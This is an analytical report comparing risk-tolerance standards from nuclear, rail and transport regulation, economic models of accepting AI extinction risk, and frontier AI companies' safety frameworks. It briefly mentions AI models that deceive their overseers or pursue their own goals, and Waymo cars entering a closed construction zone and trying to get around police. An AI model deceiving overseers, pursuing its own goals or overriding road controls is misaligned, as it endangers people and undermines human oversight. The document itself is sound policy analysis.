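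Between the two limits, an operator has to keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Much of the protection comes from this duty, because the upper limit of 1 in 10,000 a year is very permissive by itself. If all 57 million people in Britain had faced that risk from industrial plants, about 5,700 would have died each year, more than were then killed on the roads. HSE expected ALARP to keep the risk from most plants far below the upper limit.

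HSE also adopted a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for new nuclear power stations. It took the figure from Michael Barnes, who had led the Hinkley Point C inquiry. HSE chose it partly because a new station could broadly achieve it, which is a reason based on engineering rather than everyday risk.

### Large accidents and the number of reactors

HSE recognized that a limit on the risk to each neighbor could not deal with accidents that affect a whole region, so it looked at other large dangers that Britain had decided to control. After safety improvements, the industrial plants on Canvey Island, beside the Thames, had about a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties. The designers of the Thames Barrier, which protects London from floods, had to keep the yearly chance of a freak tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000. HSE inferred that a yearly chance of 1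 in 1,000 was roughly the most society would tolerate for a major disaster it could not avoid, and that people might reasonably demand a lower risk from nuclear power, which was optional.

For large accidents, HSE compared the risks with those of other potential disasters instead of everyday risks such as driving and household electricity. A frontier AI regulator could find a precedent for catastrophic risk in this part of the document, but an AI catastrophe could be far worse than a flood in London. Haugen and Rausand's *Risk acceptance criteria* quotes later British guidance that treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated chance is above 1 in 5,000 per year.

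HSE also struggled to limit the combined risk from many reactors. The 1988 version proposed that one considerable accident every 10,000 years, across all of the country's future reactors, would be just tolerable. By 1992 HSE had concluded that there must be some maximum number of reactors, but that it was difficult or impossible to say what that number was. Competing companies would propose new stations one at a time, and nobody knew how safe future designs would be. HSE therefore decided to limit the risk of a major accident at each plant and leave the total to a broad judgment. It had no control over French reactors, although an accident at some of them could affect southern England.

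Competing AI companies, some of them in other countries, also release models one at a time. If a national regulator with licensing powers and only about 35 reactors to consider gave up on a numerical limit for the total risk, an AI regulator would probably find such a limit even harder to set.

### Criticism of ALARP

ALARP may suit new technologies badly because it depends on what operators can practicably do. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that it can be too strict or too lax for them, and sometimes both at once. It is too strict because it requires an operator to keep reducing a risk that is already tolerable. It is too lax when nobody has yet found a practicable way to make a technology safe enough, because an operator can then comply and still leave a risk that the public would reject. Laxity is the greater danger for frontier AI, because developers do not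 yet have reliable ways of controlling very capable systems. The upper limit in the British scheme is meant to rule out intolerable risks, but it can do so only if somebody can estimate the risk.

Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, criticize how industry uses HSE's figures. Knochenhauer, Persson and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of Risk Criteria in Safety-Critical Industries*, report that a similar worry arose in offshore oil and gas. Engineers with a target may concentrate on showing that they meet it and pay less attention to whether the installation as a whole is as safe as it reasonably could be.

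### The safest age group as a baseline

German railway engineers took a different starting point, called minimum endogenous mortality. As Knochenhauer and colleagues explain, the principle begins with the group least likely to die, children aged 5 to 15 in rich countries, whose risk of death it puts at 2 in 10,000 per year. It assumes that each person is exposed to 20 technical systems at once, and it allows each system to contribute up to 5% of that risk:

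0.05 × (2 × 10⁻⁴) = 10⁻⁵ per year

A railway may therefore expose a person to a 1 in 100,000 chance of death each year, or 10 micromorts. Basing the limit on the group with the lowest death rate gives the strictest baseline and keeps the limit from rising with the death rate of old people. Population relativity seems to call for this choice when a risk falls on everyone.

But engineers disagree about what the baseline measures. Knochenhauer and colleagues define "endogenous" deaths as those from natural causes, such as illness. Haugen and Rausand instead count deaths caused by technology, including machines, transport, sport and do-it-yourself work. Both accounts give 2 in 10,000, even though the definitions are almost opposite and there is no reason to expect a child's risk of dying from illness to equal her risk of dying from technology.

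The 5% share is an unusual attempt to account in advance for the combined risk of many systems. If all 20 systems reached their limits, they would together add 2 in 10,000 to a child's yearly risk. Under the first definition, this would double the risk she already faced from illness. The share also depends on how many systems there are. If people were exposed to 40, each would have to stay within 2.5%, and a regulator would need to decide whether to count AI as one system or each model separately.

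A yearly limit can also become much stricter or looser when engineers convert it into an hourly one. Dividing 10⁻⁵ per year (10 micromorts) by the 8,760 hours in a year gives about 1.14 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. At that hourly risk, only someone who was on a train every hour of the year would face the full 10 micromorts. A passenger who spends 500 hours a year on trains would face 0.57 micromorts, about a seventeenth of the yearly limit.

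CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2015), a draft European standard, puts minimum endogenous mortality in an annex marked "informative", together with ALARP and the French rule, so engineers may consult it but need not follow it. *Is it safe enough?* (van Veen, 2014) explains that European law gives railways three other ways to show that a risk is acceptable. They can follow an established code of practice, compare the new system with a similar existing one, or estimate the risk explicitly. If they estimate it explicitly, they need not reduce the risk of a technical failure that could directly cause a catastrophe any further if the failure happens at most once in a billion operating hours.

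Railways set stricter targets for larger accidents. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) gives design goals of 10⁻⁷ for an accident that kills one person and 10⁻⁹ for one that kills more. The second goal is the same for two deaths as for two thousand, so it is much cruder for large accidents than a societal risk curve. It may be adequate for trains, since the number of people on a train is limited.

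Van Veen, a railway safety consultant, points out that the European method applies to changes in a railway and assumes that the existing railway is safe. He adds that companies often fill in their own risk matrix, a grid of probability and severity, so one company may call a risk unacceptable when another would only consider reducing it. IRB chairs disagree similarly about research risks. For an entirely new system, analysts must rely on educated guesses and can include only the dangers they have thought of.

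### At least as safe as before

A 2003 French decree, quoted in guidance from STRMTG, the national agency for the safety of guided transport, requires any new public transport system to provide an overall level of safety at least equivalent to the existing one. This standard does not depend on a death rate from daily life. A 2017 decree kept the requirement, which covers passengers, staff and third parties, so the safety assessment of a new tram line must include pedestrians who may never ride it.

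This kind of rule suits cases where a new system replaces an old one. If a new tram is no more dangerous than the one it replaces, the people along the route are no worse off. Passengers benefit from the tram and bear part of the risk. The rule also prevents the gradual rise in total risk that a post-AI baseline allows.

The rule's weakness is that it limits only the overall risk. Knochenhauer and colleagues note that the supplier may decide how to distribute that risk among different dangers. Suppose the old trams on a route killed two passengers and two pedestrians every ten years, and new ones would kill no passengers and three pedestrians. The total would fall from four to three, but pedestrians would face more danger to make passengers safer. The rule also gives no special protection against large accidents, except to the extent that the old system was already good at preventing them.

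France now applies the same principle to automated road transport, such as driverless shuttles. Some of these have no predecessor to serve as a reference, and for them STRMTG's *Technical Guide for “GAME” demonstration for ARTS* calls for a detailed risk analysis instead. Frontier AI would usually fall into this category, because its most serious risks do not replace existing ones.

The table gives the limits in the same unit. The American figure applies to an average neighbor, whereas the British limits apply to any member of the public, including the person most at risk.

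| Rule | Where the figure comes from | Permitted risk of death (micromorts per year) |
|---|---|---|
| UK, maximum for the public | A tenth of the highest risk that large groups of workers ordinarily accept | 100 |
| UK, benchmark for new nuclear stations | A public inquiry and what new stations can achieve | 10 |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | 5% of the death rate of children aged 5 to 15 | 10 |
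| UK, broadly acceptable | Risks that do not change people's ordinary behavior | 1 |
| US nuclear goal for prompt deaths | 0.1% of the risk of other accidents | 0.67 |
| French rule | The existing transport system | No fixed number |

### Why one in a million spread

HSE reported in 1992 that regulators of other industrial risks in Britain were using its approach and that the approach had attracted attention around the world. It spread partly because HSE was responsible for many industries. In 2001, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the nuclear framework to all of them, and most of those who commented on the draft were favorable. Oil companies operating off the British coast had to work with the same limits as nuclear operators. Risktec now describes one in a million per year as the generally recognized international level for a broadly acceptable risk in hazardous industries.

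The number is also convenient. It is round, most people regard it as tiny, and a company that needs a target can cite a respected regulator instead of defending its own figure. Once several industries use it, a regulator who chooses a different one has to explain why. None of this is evidence that the number is right, and agreement among regulators is weaker evidence if they copied one another than if they reached the number separately.

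"One in a million" can also refer to different amounts of risk, depending on the period it covers. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration adopted a lifetime risk of one in a million as the acceptable cancer risk from traces of animal drugs in meat. HSE's limit of one in a million per year allows almost 80 times as much risk over a 78-year life.

Later sources often repeated HSE's number without its conditions. A table that gives only the number leaves out the requirement for a benefit and proper precautions, as well as the setting, which was a single plant with a limited number of neighbors. If 10,000 people live near a plant and each faces a one-in-a-million annual risk, the plant will kill one of them about every 100 years on average. Applied to everyone in the world, the same limit would allow about 8,300 deaths a year. HSE never argued that a risk on that scale was too small to be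 worth reducing.

### Comparing driverless cars with human drivers

Driverless cars are the most direct test of an everyday baseline for AI, because an AI system takes over a familiar activity with well-known dangers. A German ethics commission recommended in 2017 that automated cars should cause less harm than human drivers, a principle known as a positive risk balance. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) specifies a comparison with a state-of-the-art car driven by a person. That is a stricter baseline than the average car on the road, which is older and has fewer safety features.

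United Nations and European Union rules also use human driving as the baseline, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025). The review finds it unclear how developers should account for anything beyond net accident statistics, such as who gets hurt. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) similarly reports the view that "safe enough" is "not just a number, it is an argument".

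Waymo, a sister company of Google, has the longest record. It compares the number of crashes per mile its cars have with nobody at the wheel to an estimated rate for human drivers in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that over more than 270 million miles through June 2026, Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

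This makes Waymo's cars between five and six times as safe by that measure, which exceeds the four to five times that survey respondents wanted before they would tolerate a self-driving car. Outsiders can check part of the calculation because American companies must report crashes of automated cars to the federal government. Insurance claims provide another check. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024) examined 25.3 million of Waymo's miles and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than with human drivers. The data on human drivers came from the insurer Swiss Re, but Waymo employees helped write the study, so it is only partly independent.

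The evidence about deaths is much thinner. The United States has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so 270 million miles of average human driving would involve only about three deaths. Even if Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes over that distance, the 95% upper bound on their death rate would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles, barely below the human average. Waymo's record therefore strongly supports a claim about injuries but cannot show much about deaths, which most of the nuclear and railway limits are based on.

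### Why a better average did not settle the matter

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Fortune reports that several had entered a section closed for construction, and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no crashes or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, November 2026) reports that the company had also issued two safety recalls by the end of the month, one without a fix yet.

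The 82% figure and the freeway ban are compatible. The incidents injured nobody, so they would not change the injury statistics, but a car that drives into a construction zone could easily kill a worker. An average over all of Waymo's driving is also weak evidence of how its cars behave in a rare situation on one type of road. A human driver who tried to get around a police roadblock might lose their license too, and few people would think a perfect driving record should prevent that.

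Driverless cars can also fail together. When one person misreads a road closure, other drivers may still read it correctly, but all of a company's cars may run the same software and make the same mistake. The company can correct them all with one update, which it couldn't do with human drivers, but until then the fault remains wherever the cars operate. Past crash rates may not reflect such a fault if the conditions that trigger it have not yet occurred.

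Who bears the risk also matters. Passengers choose to ride in a driverless car and benefit from the ride, while road workers and other drivers have no say. If driverless cars greatly reduced deaths among passengers but slightly increased them among road workers, they could have a positive risk balance, but the workers could still reasonably object.

The average still matters. If Waymo's figures are right, keeping its cars off the road altogether would lead to more injuries, and keeping them off freeways may do so too. California's decision was defensible partly because its scope was narrow.

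### What these regulators had to work with

All these regulators could roughly bound the harm. A crash involves the people in and around a few vehicles. HSE chose a nuclear accident with 100 to 1,000 eventual deaths as its reference point because its calculations suggested that much larger accidents were substantially less likely. For frontier AI, the worst outcome people discuss is the death of everyone, and nobody has comparable calculations to show that smaller catastrophes matter more.

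The regulators also knew roughly who was exposed. The NRC could set a goal for the people around a plant, and France could require operators to consider passengers, staff and pedestrians. HSE faced an exception in the French reactors across the Channel, which posed a risk to people in Britain but were outside its control. This problem is normal for frontier AI, because many of the people at risk live in countries whose governments had no part in approving the model.

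Regulators could use data on failures to estimate the risk of accidents that had never happened. Nuclear engineers, for example, know how often pumps and valves fail, and they combine these rates to estimate the chance of a larger accident. HSE admitted that it could not predict how often operators would seriously misunderstand a reactor, as they had at Three Mile Island, and that old data were little help. It still judged that such factors would raise the probability of a large release less than tenfold, partly because reactors shut down automatically and operators usually have time to think. AI developers have no comparable failure rates for models that deceive their overseers, and no good reason yet to think that their risk estimates are accurate to within a factor of ten.

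Finally, someone had the authority to decide whether the risks were acceptable. HSE could refuse a license, and it insisted that weighing the benefits of nuclear power against its risks was a matter for "Parliament and the public". Companies can help set limits. Knochenhauer and colleagues report that Norwegian rules require offshore oil operators to define their own criteria for acceptable risk, much as AI developers write their own thresholds. But the operators are overseen by a regulator that can inspect their installations.

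The freeway ban shows how much that authority depends on being able to reverse a decision. California could take Waymo's cars off freeways within days and can let them return when the company fixes the fault. A government could order an AI company to withdraw a model that runs on the company's own computers, but if the company has published the model's weights, other people will still have copies.

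## Economic models that set AI risk against existing mortality

The nuclear and railway regulators used existing deaths to set a low limit on the risk a new technology could add. Some economists and philosophers use the same deaths to argue for accepting far more risk. About 170,000 people die every day. If advanced AI could prevent many of those deaths, going without it would also lead to deaths, so even a dangerous system might be worth building.

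### A break-even example

Suppose a woman expects to live another 40 years. An AI system would give her an expected L years if it goes well and kill her at once if it fails, which has probability p. Her life expectancy with the system is (1 − p) × L, so she gains years if:

(1 − p) × L > 40, which gives p < 1 − 40/L

If L is 80, she gains as long as the chance of failure is below 50%. If L is 1,000, the cut-off is 96%, and if L is 42, it is just under 5%. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on L, and nobody has data on L, although actuaries can estimate the 40 years quite well.

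The acceptable risk also depends on who takes it. With L fixed at 80, a student who expects 60 more years should accept a risk of up to 25%, while her grandmother, who expects eight, should accept up to 90%. Population relativity therefore affects this argument too, but here there is a reason for it, because the grandmother has less to lose and more to gain.

The daily-life standard uses everyday risk to limit what researchers may impose on people who get nothing in return, so the permitted risk is tiny. The break-even example can allow a far larger risk because it treats everyday mortality as a loss that the gamble might reduce. A 50% chance of death is 500,000 micromorts, while the average American's risk of dying on the road is 135 micromorts a year.

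An AI developer who appeals to existing mortality is relying on the benefit AI might bring, and so is in effect asking for the test that institutional review boards apply to treatments that may help a child. The developer would have to show that the gamble is at least as good as the alternatives, such as building the system later.

### Growth, longer lives and the risk of extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how large a risk of extinction would be worth accepting for faster economic growth. In the simpler of two models, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone for each year it runs. Jones, a Stanford economist, made up the 1% for illustration. The best policy is to run the AI until

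v = g/δ = 10% / 1% = 10

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For the average American v is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption is around $40,000. It rises as people get richer, since they have more to lose and less use for extra money.

How fast v rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, v reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2, consumption needs to rise by only 57%, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% chance. But if the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is only 5, which is below v's starting value of 6, and people should never run the AI. Doubling the estimated risk can therefore change the best policy from accepting a 33%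 chance of extinction to never running the AI, and forecasters disagree about AI risk by much more than a factor of two.

Jones's second model allows AI to lengthen lives. The risk of extinction now comes all at once, and the cut-off is:

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

U is the total welfare of the population over time, with later years discounted. The formula has the same form as 1 − 40/L, with welfare in place of years. If γ is 2, the welfare from a year of life is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's. This is 6 today, and it stays below 7 however much consumption grows. With Jones's other assumptions, including 2% growth without AI, U is 325 without AI and about 342 if AI raises growth to 10%, so the cut-off is 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, U rises to 458 and the cut-off to 29%.

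| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, longer lives matter far more than wealth. Even without longer lives, the 4.9% cut-off equals about 360 years of the average American's risk of dying on the road. Jones points out that the cut-offs may be too high because the model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population.

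### How much to spend on lowering the risk

A gamble can be worth taking and still be worth making safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that someone will develop advanced AI and asks what people should pay to reduce the danger. US agencies value an average American life at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If s is the share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk, then:

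s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. Jones's cautious figures are 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 for the value of life, which multiply to 1.8%.

The full model gives much more. Its main case has a 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, or over $13,000 a year per American, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. Since nobody has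 measured how well money reduces AI risk, the case for spending a lot is stronger than the case for any particular percentage.

These results give no weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more government spending on preventing catastrophes.

Jones's two papers should be read together, much as ALARP combines an upper limit on risk with a duty to keep reducing it. A developer who cites the 29% cut-off as a reason to build AI relies on a high value of life, and that same value implies very large spending on safety.

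### Bostrom's argument about timing

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on human extinction risk, applies the mortality argument to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. The analysis covers only people alive today.

Bostrom's simplest model is the break-even example with L at 1,400 years. That is how long people would live on average if their risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. The cut-off is 97%. More generally, launching at once raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if:

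p < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the cut-off would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. In a comment under the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom told a reader that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" based on this model, which leaves out many important factors, would be misleading.

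The later models let people wait while safety research lowers the risk. If the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r, the wait that gives the highest life expectancy is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk of catastrophe falls faster than people lose their chance of a longer life by dying before the launch. The last column below, calculated from the formula, gives the risk at which waiting is no longer worthwhile.

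| Fall in risk per year | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% | Risk at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers get a highly capable system to study. He therefore thinks a pause of months or a few years would be most useful at that stage, and that it can even make sense to reach that stage sooner. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The paper also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as pushing the work into military programs or becoming a permanent ban, and Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

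### The cost of waiting

Comparing developing AI now with never developing it exaggerates the risk worth taking if a short delay would make AI much safer. Jones's growth model uses that comparison, though Jones concedes that it may be best to wait until the risk can fall no further. *"The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk"* (Houlden, 2024) added pauses to Jones's model, and after a later correction to the code, pausing was the best choice in some cases.

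Bostrom's timing models address the objection directly, but the basic one overstates the harm of waiting. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, which gives them an average of 40 years of remaining life. The actual rate is about 0.75% (170,000 deaths a day), because most people now alive are not old. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, using 0.75% in the same formula lengthens the best wait from 8 months to about 11 years and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to 6%. The wait would be somewhat shorter in practice, since the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, but this correction changes the result from a brief pause to a long one.

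### Whether extra years are worth as much

The break-even formula gives the thousandth year of life the same weight as the next one. Economists usually discount the future, and a discount rate of 3% a year lowers the cut-off from 97% to about 44%. No value of L can then raise it above about 45%, so the cut-off no longer depends almost entirely on L.

People may also value additional years less the more they already have. Bostrom grants that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, which is the break-even gamble when L is 80. One of the later models includes a mild version of this preference, which makes the best waits somewhat longer.

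A stronger version, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, is that life beyond about 70 adds little. Bostrom replies that old age now seems unappealing because of illness, loneliness and lost abilities, which superintelligence might cure. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but we can infer little from it about the value of a thousand more years.

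Half of Noetel's Australian respondents refused even a 1% risk of catastrophe for benefits that included 20 more years of life, which is harder to reconcile with these models. Counting only the extra years, someone who expects to live 40 more years would break even at a 33% risk. The respondents may have doubted the offer or misjudged the numbers, but they may also have cared about things other than how long they would live.

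### A speculative benefit

Bostrom wrote that the figure of 1,400 years was "picked somewhat arbitrarily" as an illustration. One could allow for doubt by lowering L. If there is only a 1% chance that an AI that spares humanity also extends life to 1,400 years, and people otherwise still get 40, L is 53.6 years and the cut-off is still 25%. Under the formula, someone who thinks radical life extension very unlikely would still have to accept a one-in-four chance of death. This is a reason to distrust the formula when nearly all of the benefit comes from a remote possibility.

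An average can also hide who gets the extra years. If one person in ten lives to 1,400 and everyone else gains nothing, L averages 176 years and the cut-off is 77%. Adding up the benefits makes the gamble look attractive, even though nine people in ten would take on the risk and get no extra years.

Medicine might also extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would justify waiting much longer, but notes that progress has been slow.

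### People outside the calculation

Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, and told critics that the interests of existing people may be one component of a more complex view. Giving future people even a little weight makes a large difference. One reader reran the basic timing model with a 20% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, and assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. The wait rose from 8 months to 11 years. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, similarly found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors should accept a higher risk.

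Jones shows that counting future people can also favor gambling on AI, because they would live longer too. If AI doubled every future lifespan, a utilitarian who did not discount the future would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction. But this assumes that nobody would ever get the longer lives without the gamble. If safer research could deliver them a century later, most future people would benefit anyway, and there would be little reason to risk their existence.

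The surgery analogy also fails on consent, because a patient can refuse an operation but nobody can opt out of extinction. Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* criticizes Bostrom for not discussing consent and argues that developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. Bostrom replied to a similar objection that one can analyze a choice without settling who should make it. That is a fair defense of the calculation, but it means a favorable result does not entitle a developer to go ahead. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, and his majority rule would still expose billions of people to a risk they might have refused.

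## Published frontier AI thresholds and the three criticisms

AI companies have mostly decided for themselves how much risk to impose on other people. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) observe that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have largely defined the existing thresholds. Researchers, legislators and an industry body have proposed others. Most of the proposals below give no acceptable level of risk, and none explicitly uses the risks of everyday life as its limit. Some borrow figures from other industries, and a few of those figures come from everyday risk.

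### Probabilities and scenarios

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues made the main case for thresholds that state a probability. One threshold they describe would limit how many percentage points an AI system may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of economic damage. They left both numbers blank. They discuss setting such numbers by starting from other industries' limits, weighing harms against benefits, or asking the public what it would accept, but none of these methods leads to a single figure. Other industries' limits for an accident with 1,000 deaths differ by a factor of 100,000. Jones's model of benefits gives cut-offs for extinction risk between 1.9% and 95%. Noetel's Australian respondents seemed far stricter when the question mentioned aviation than when it mentioned a 1% risk.

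In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) want every developer to commit to a risk tolerance, a level of risk it will not exceed. They prefer to express it as probability times severity per unit of time. Where severity is hard to measure, a developer could describe a scenario and limit its probability. Their example is a limit of 10% per year on the chance that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure.

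The example only illustrates the form of a tolerance, but it shows that the same number can allow very different levels of risk. If the chance were 10% every year, the chance of at least one such attack in ten years would be about 65%. If ten developers each used up a separate allowance of 10%, the chance would be about 65% in a single year. "Damage" could also mean anything from a short power cut to thousands of deaths.

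Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process, much as the US aviation regulator sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic failures. Until then, they think developers should consult the public and justify any significant departure from other industries' norms, such as accepting more risk than aviation does. They also define the tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems, which in principle deals with aggregation. But a company that sets its own tolerance cannot know how much of the total its competitors will use.

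Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, are more doubtful that an estimate can supply a clear limit. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that estimates for rare or new kinds of catastrophe may only give a very broad range. It recommends wide safety margins and "good, not perfect" thresholds, and it asks developers to distinguish "minimal" from "substantial" increases in risk by comparing them with a suitable base case. That base case is what people could do without the model, not the risks of daily life that the research rules use to define "minimal." The paper recommends thresholds for some outcomes but leaves explicit red lines to developers and governments.

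### Figures borrowed from engineering

*Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, an online forum post, collects limits from fields such as construction, aviation and nuclear power. The table converts some of them into ordinary probabilities.

| Structure and type of failure | Highest acceptable probability per year |
|---|---|
| US hospital, sudden and widespread collapse | 1 in 10 million |
| European concert hall or grandstand, structural failure | 1 in 10 million |
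| Ordinary US building, sudden and widespread collapse | 1 in 1.4 million |
| US road bridge, structural failure | 1 in 320,000 |
| Large Chinese public building, sudden failure | 1 in 74,000 |
| US nuclear reactor, damage to the core | 1 in 10,000 |

The post argues that many people are too comfortable with chances of human extinction far above the limits that protect individual lives. It concludes that when everyone's life is at stake and there is no second chance, the acceptable risk should be considerably lower than for the collapse of a skyscraper. It does not give a figure for AI. If a regulator applied the hospital standard to extinction, the limit would be 1 in 10 million per year, a tenth of the common limit of 1 in a million. Among 8.3 billion people, that is 830 expected deaths a year.

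The argument is persuasive as a comparison of stakes, because it would be strange to hold a concert hall to a stricter safety standard than the future of everyone in the world. But it does not give a particular number, because the standards vary. The European target for a concert hall is more than a hundred times stricter than the Chinese target for a large public building, although different definitions of failure may explain part of the gap. The standards also apply to one structure at a time. If fifty AI models a year each met the hospital standard, together they could add a 5 in a million chance of extinction, or about 41,500 expected deaths.

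The post also assumes that humanity faces no looming threat that only superintelligence could avert. Bostrom would disagree, because he counts aging as such a threat. Building standards don't account for the benefit of averting a threat like that.

*Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* traces the reactor figure to the US goal of keeping a plant's risk below 0.1% of people's existing risk of death from accidents or cancer. Analysts calculated the absolute figures from American death rates in the 1980s, and nobody has updated them. An AI regulator who copied the reactor limit would be basing it partly on how often Americans died in accidents forty years ago. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, treat the same industries more cautiously. They look for features of risk management that made nuclear power and aviation safe, which a regulator could adopt without adopting the numbers.

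### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind leave undefined

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest American developers, says in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that most company frameworks work in two steps. The company first checks whether a model has a capability that could enable extreme harm. If it does, the company adds safeguards and then judges whether the remaining risk is low enough to keep training the model or release it.

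An acceptable level of risk would belong in the second step, but the frameworks are vague there. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon requires ones that "appropriately mitigate" it. The Forum leaves the question of how much risk is acceptable to public debate. An industry body can reasonably decline to answer that question for everyone, but its members release models in the meantime, and each release involves a judgment about how much risk is acceptable.

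OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it is unclear what probability of such a harm OpenAI would accept. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, makes a similar complaint that the framework leaves it unclear how much assurance about the safeguards would be enough. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit new laws, but said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation. The newer document covers "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", which also leaves the acceptable probability open.

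Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. An earlier version linked these levels to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but defined neither "heightened" nor "severe", as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out. That version also set no criteria for accepting the risk that a model pursues its own goals, because its thresholds for that risk were exploratory. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 update, welcomes a higher security standard for misuse risks but finds that the framework still depends on the company's internal judgment.

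### Anthropic's change of approach

Anthropic once promised to keep risk below an absolute level but never gave that level a number. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first policy matched each capability level with the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time.

The company gave up that promise in February 2026. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report has to describe the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify it. The policy also includes recommendations for the whole industry. One is that a developer whose model could help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons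 should have a strong argument that such people will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic plans to follow many of these recommendations but does not commit to following them if other developers do not.

Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stops to build safeguards and the others carry on, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful company will lose its chance to do safety research on the most capable models. Under the policy, Anthropic will still delay development if it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay will last until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will also acknowledge when the absolute risk is large, even if its own contribution looks small compared with its rivals'. Its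 board and an independent trust must both approve any decision to go ahead in which that comparison plays a major role.

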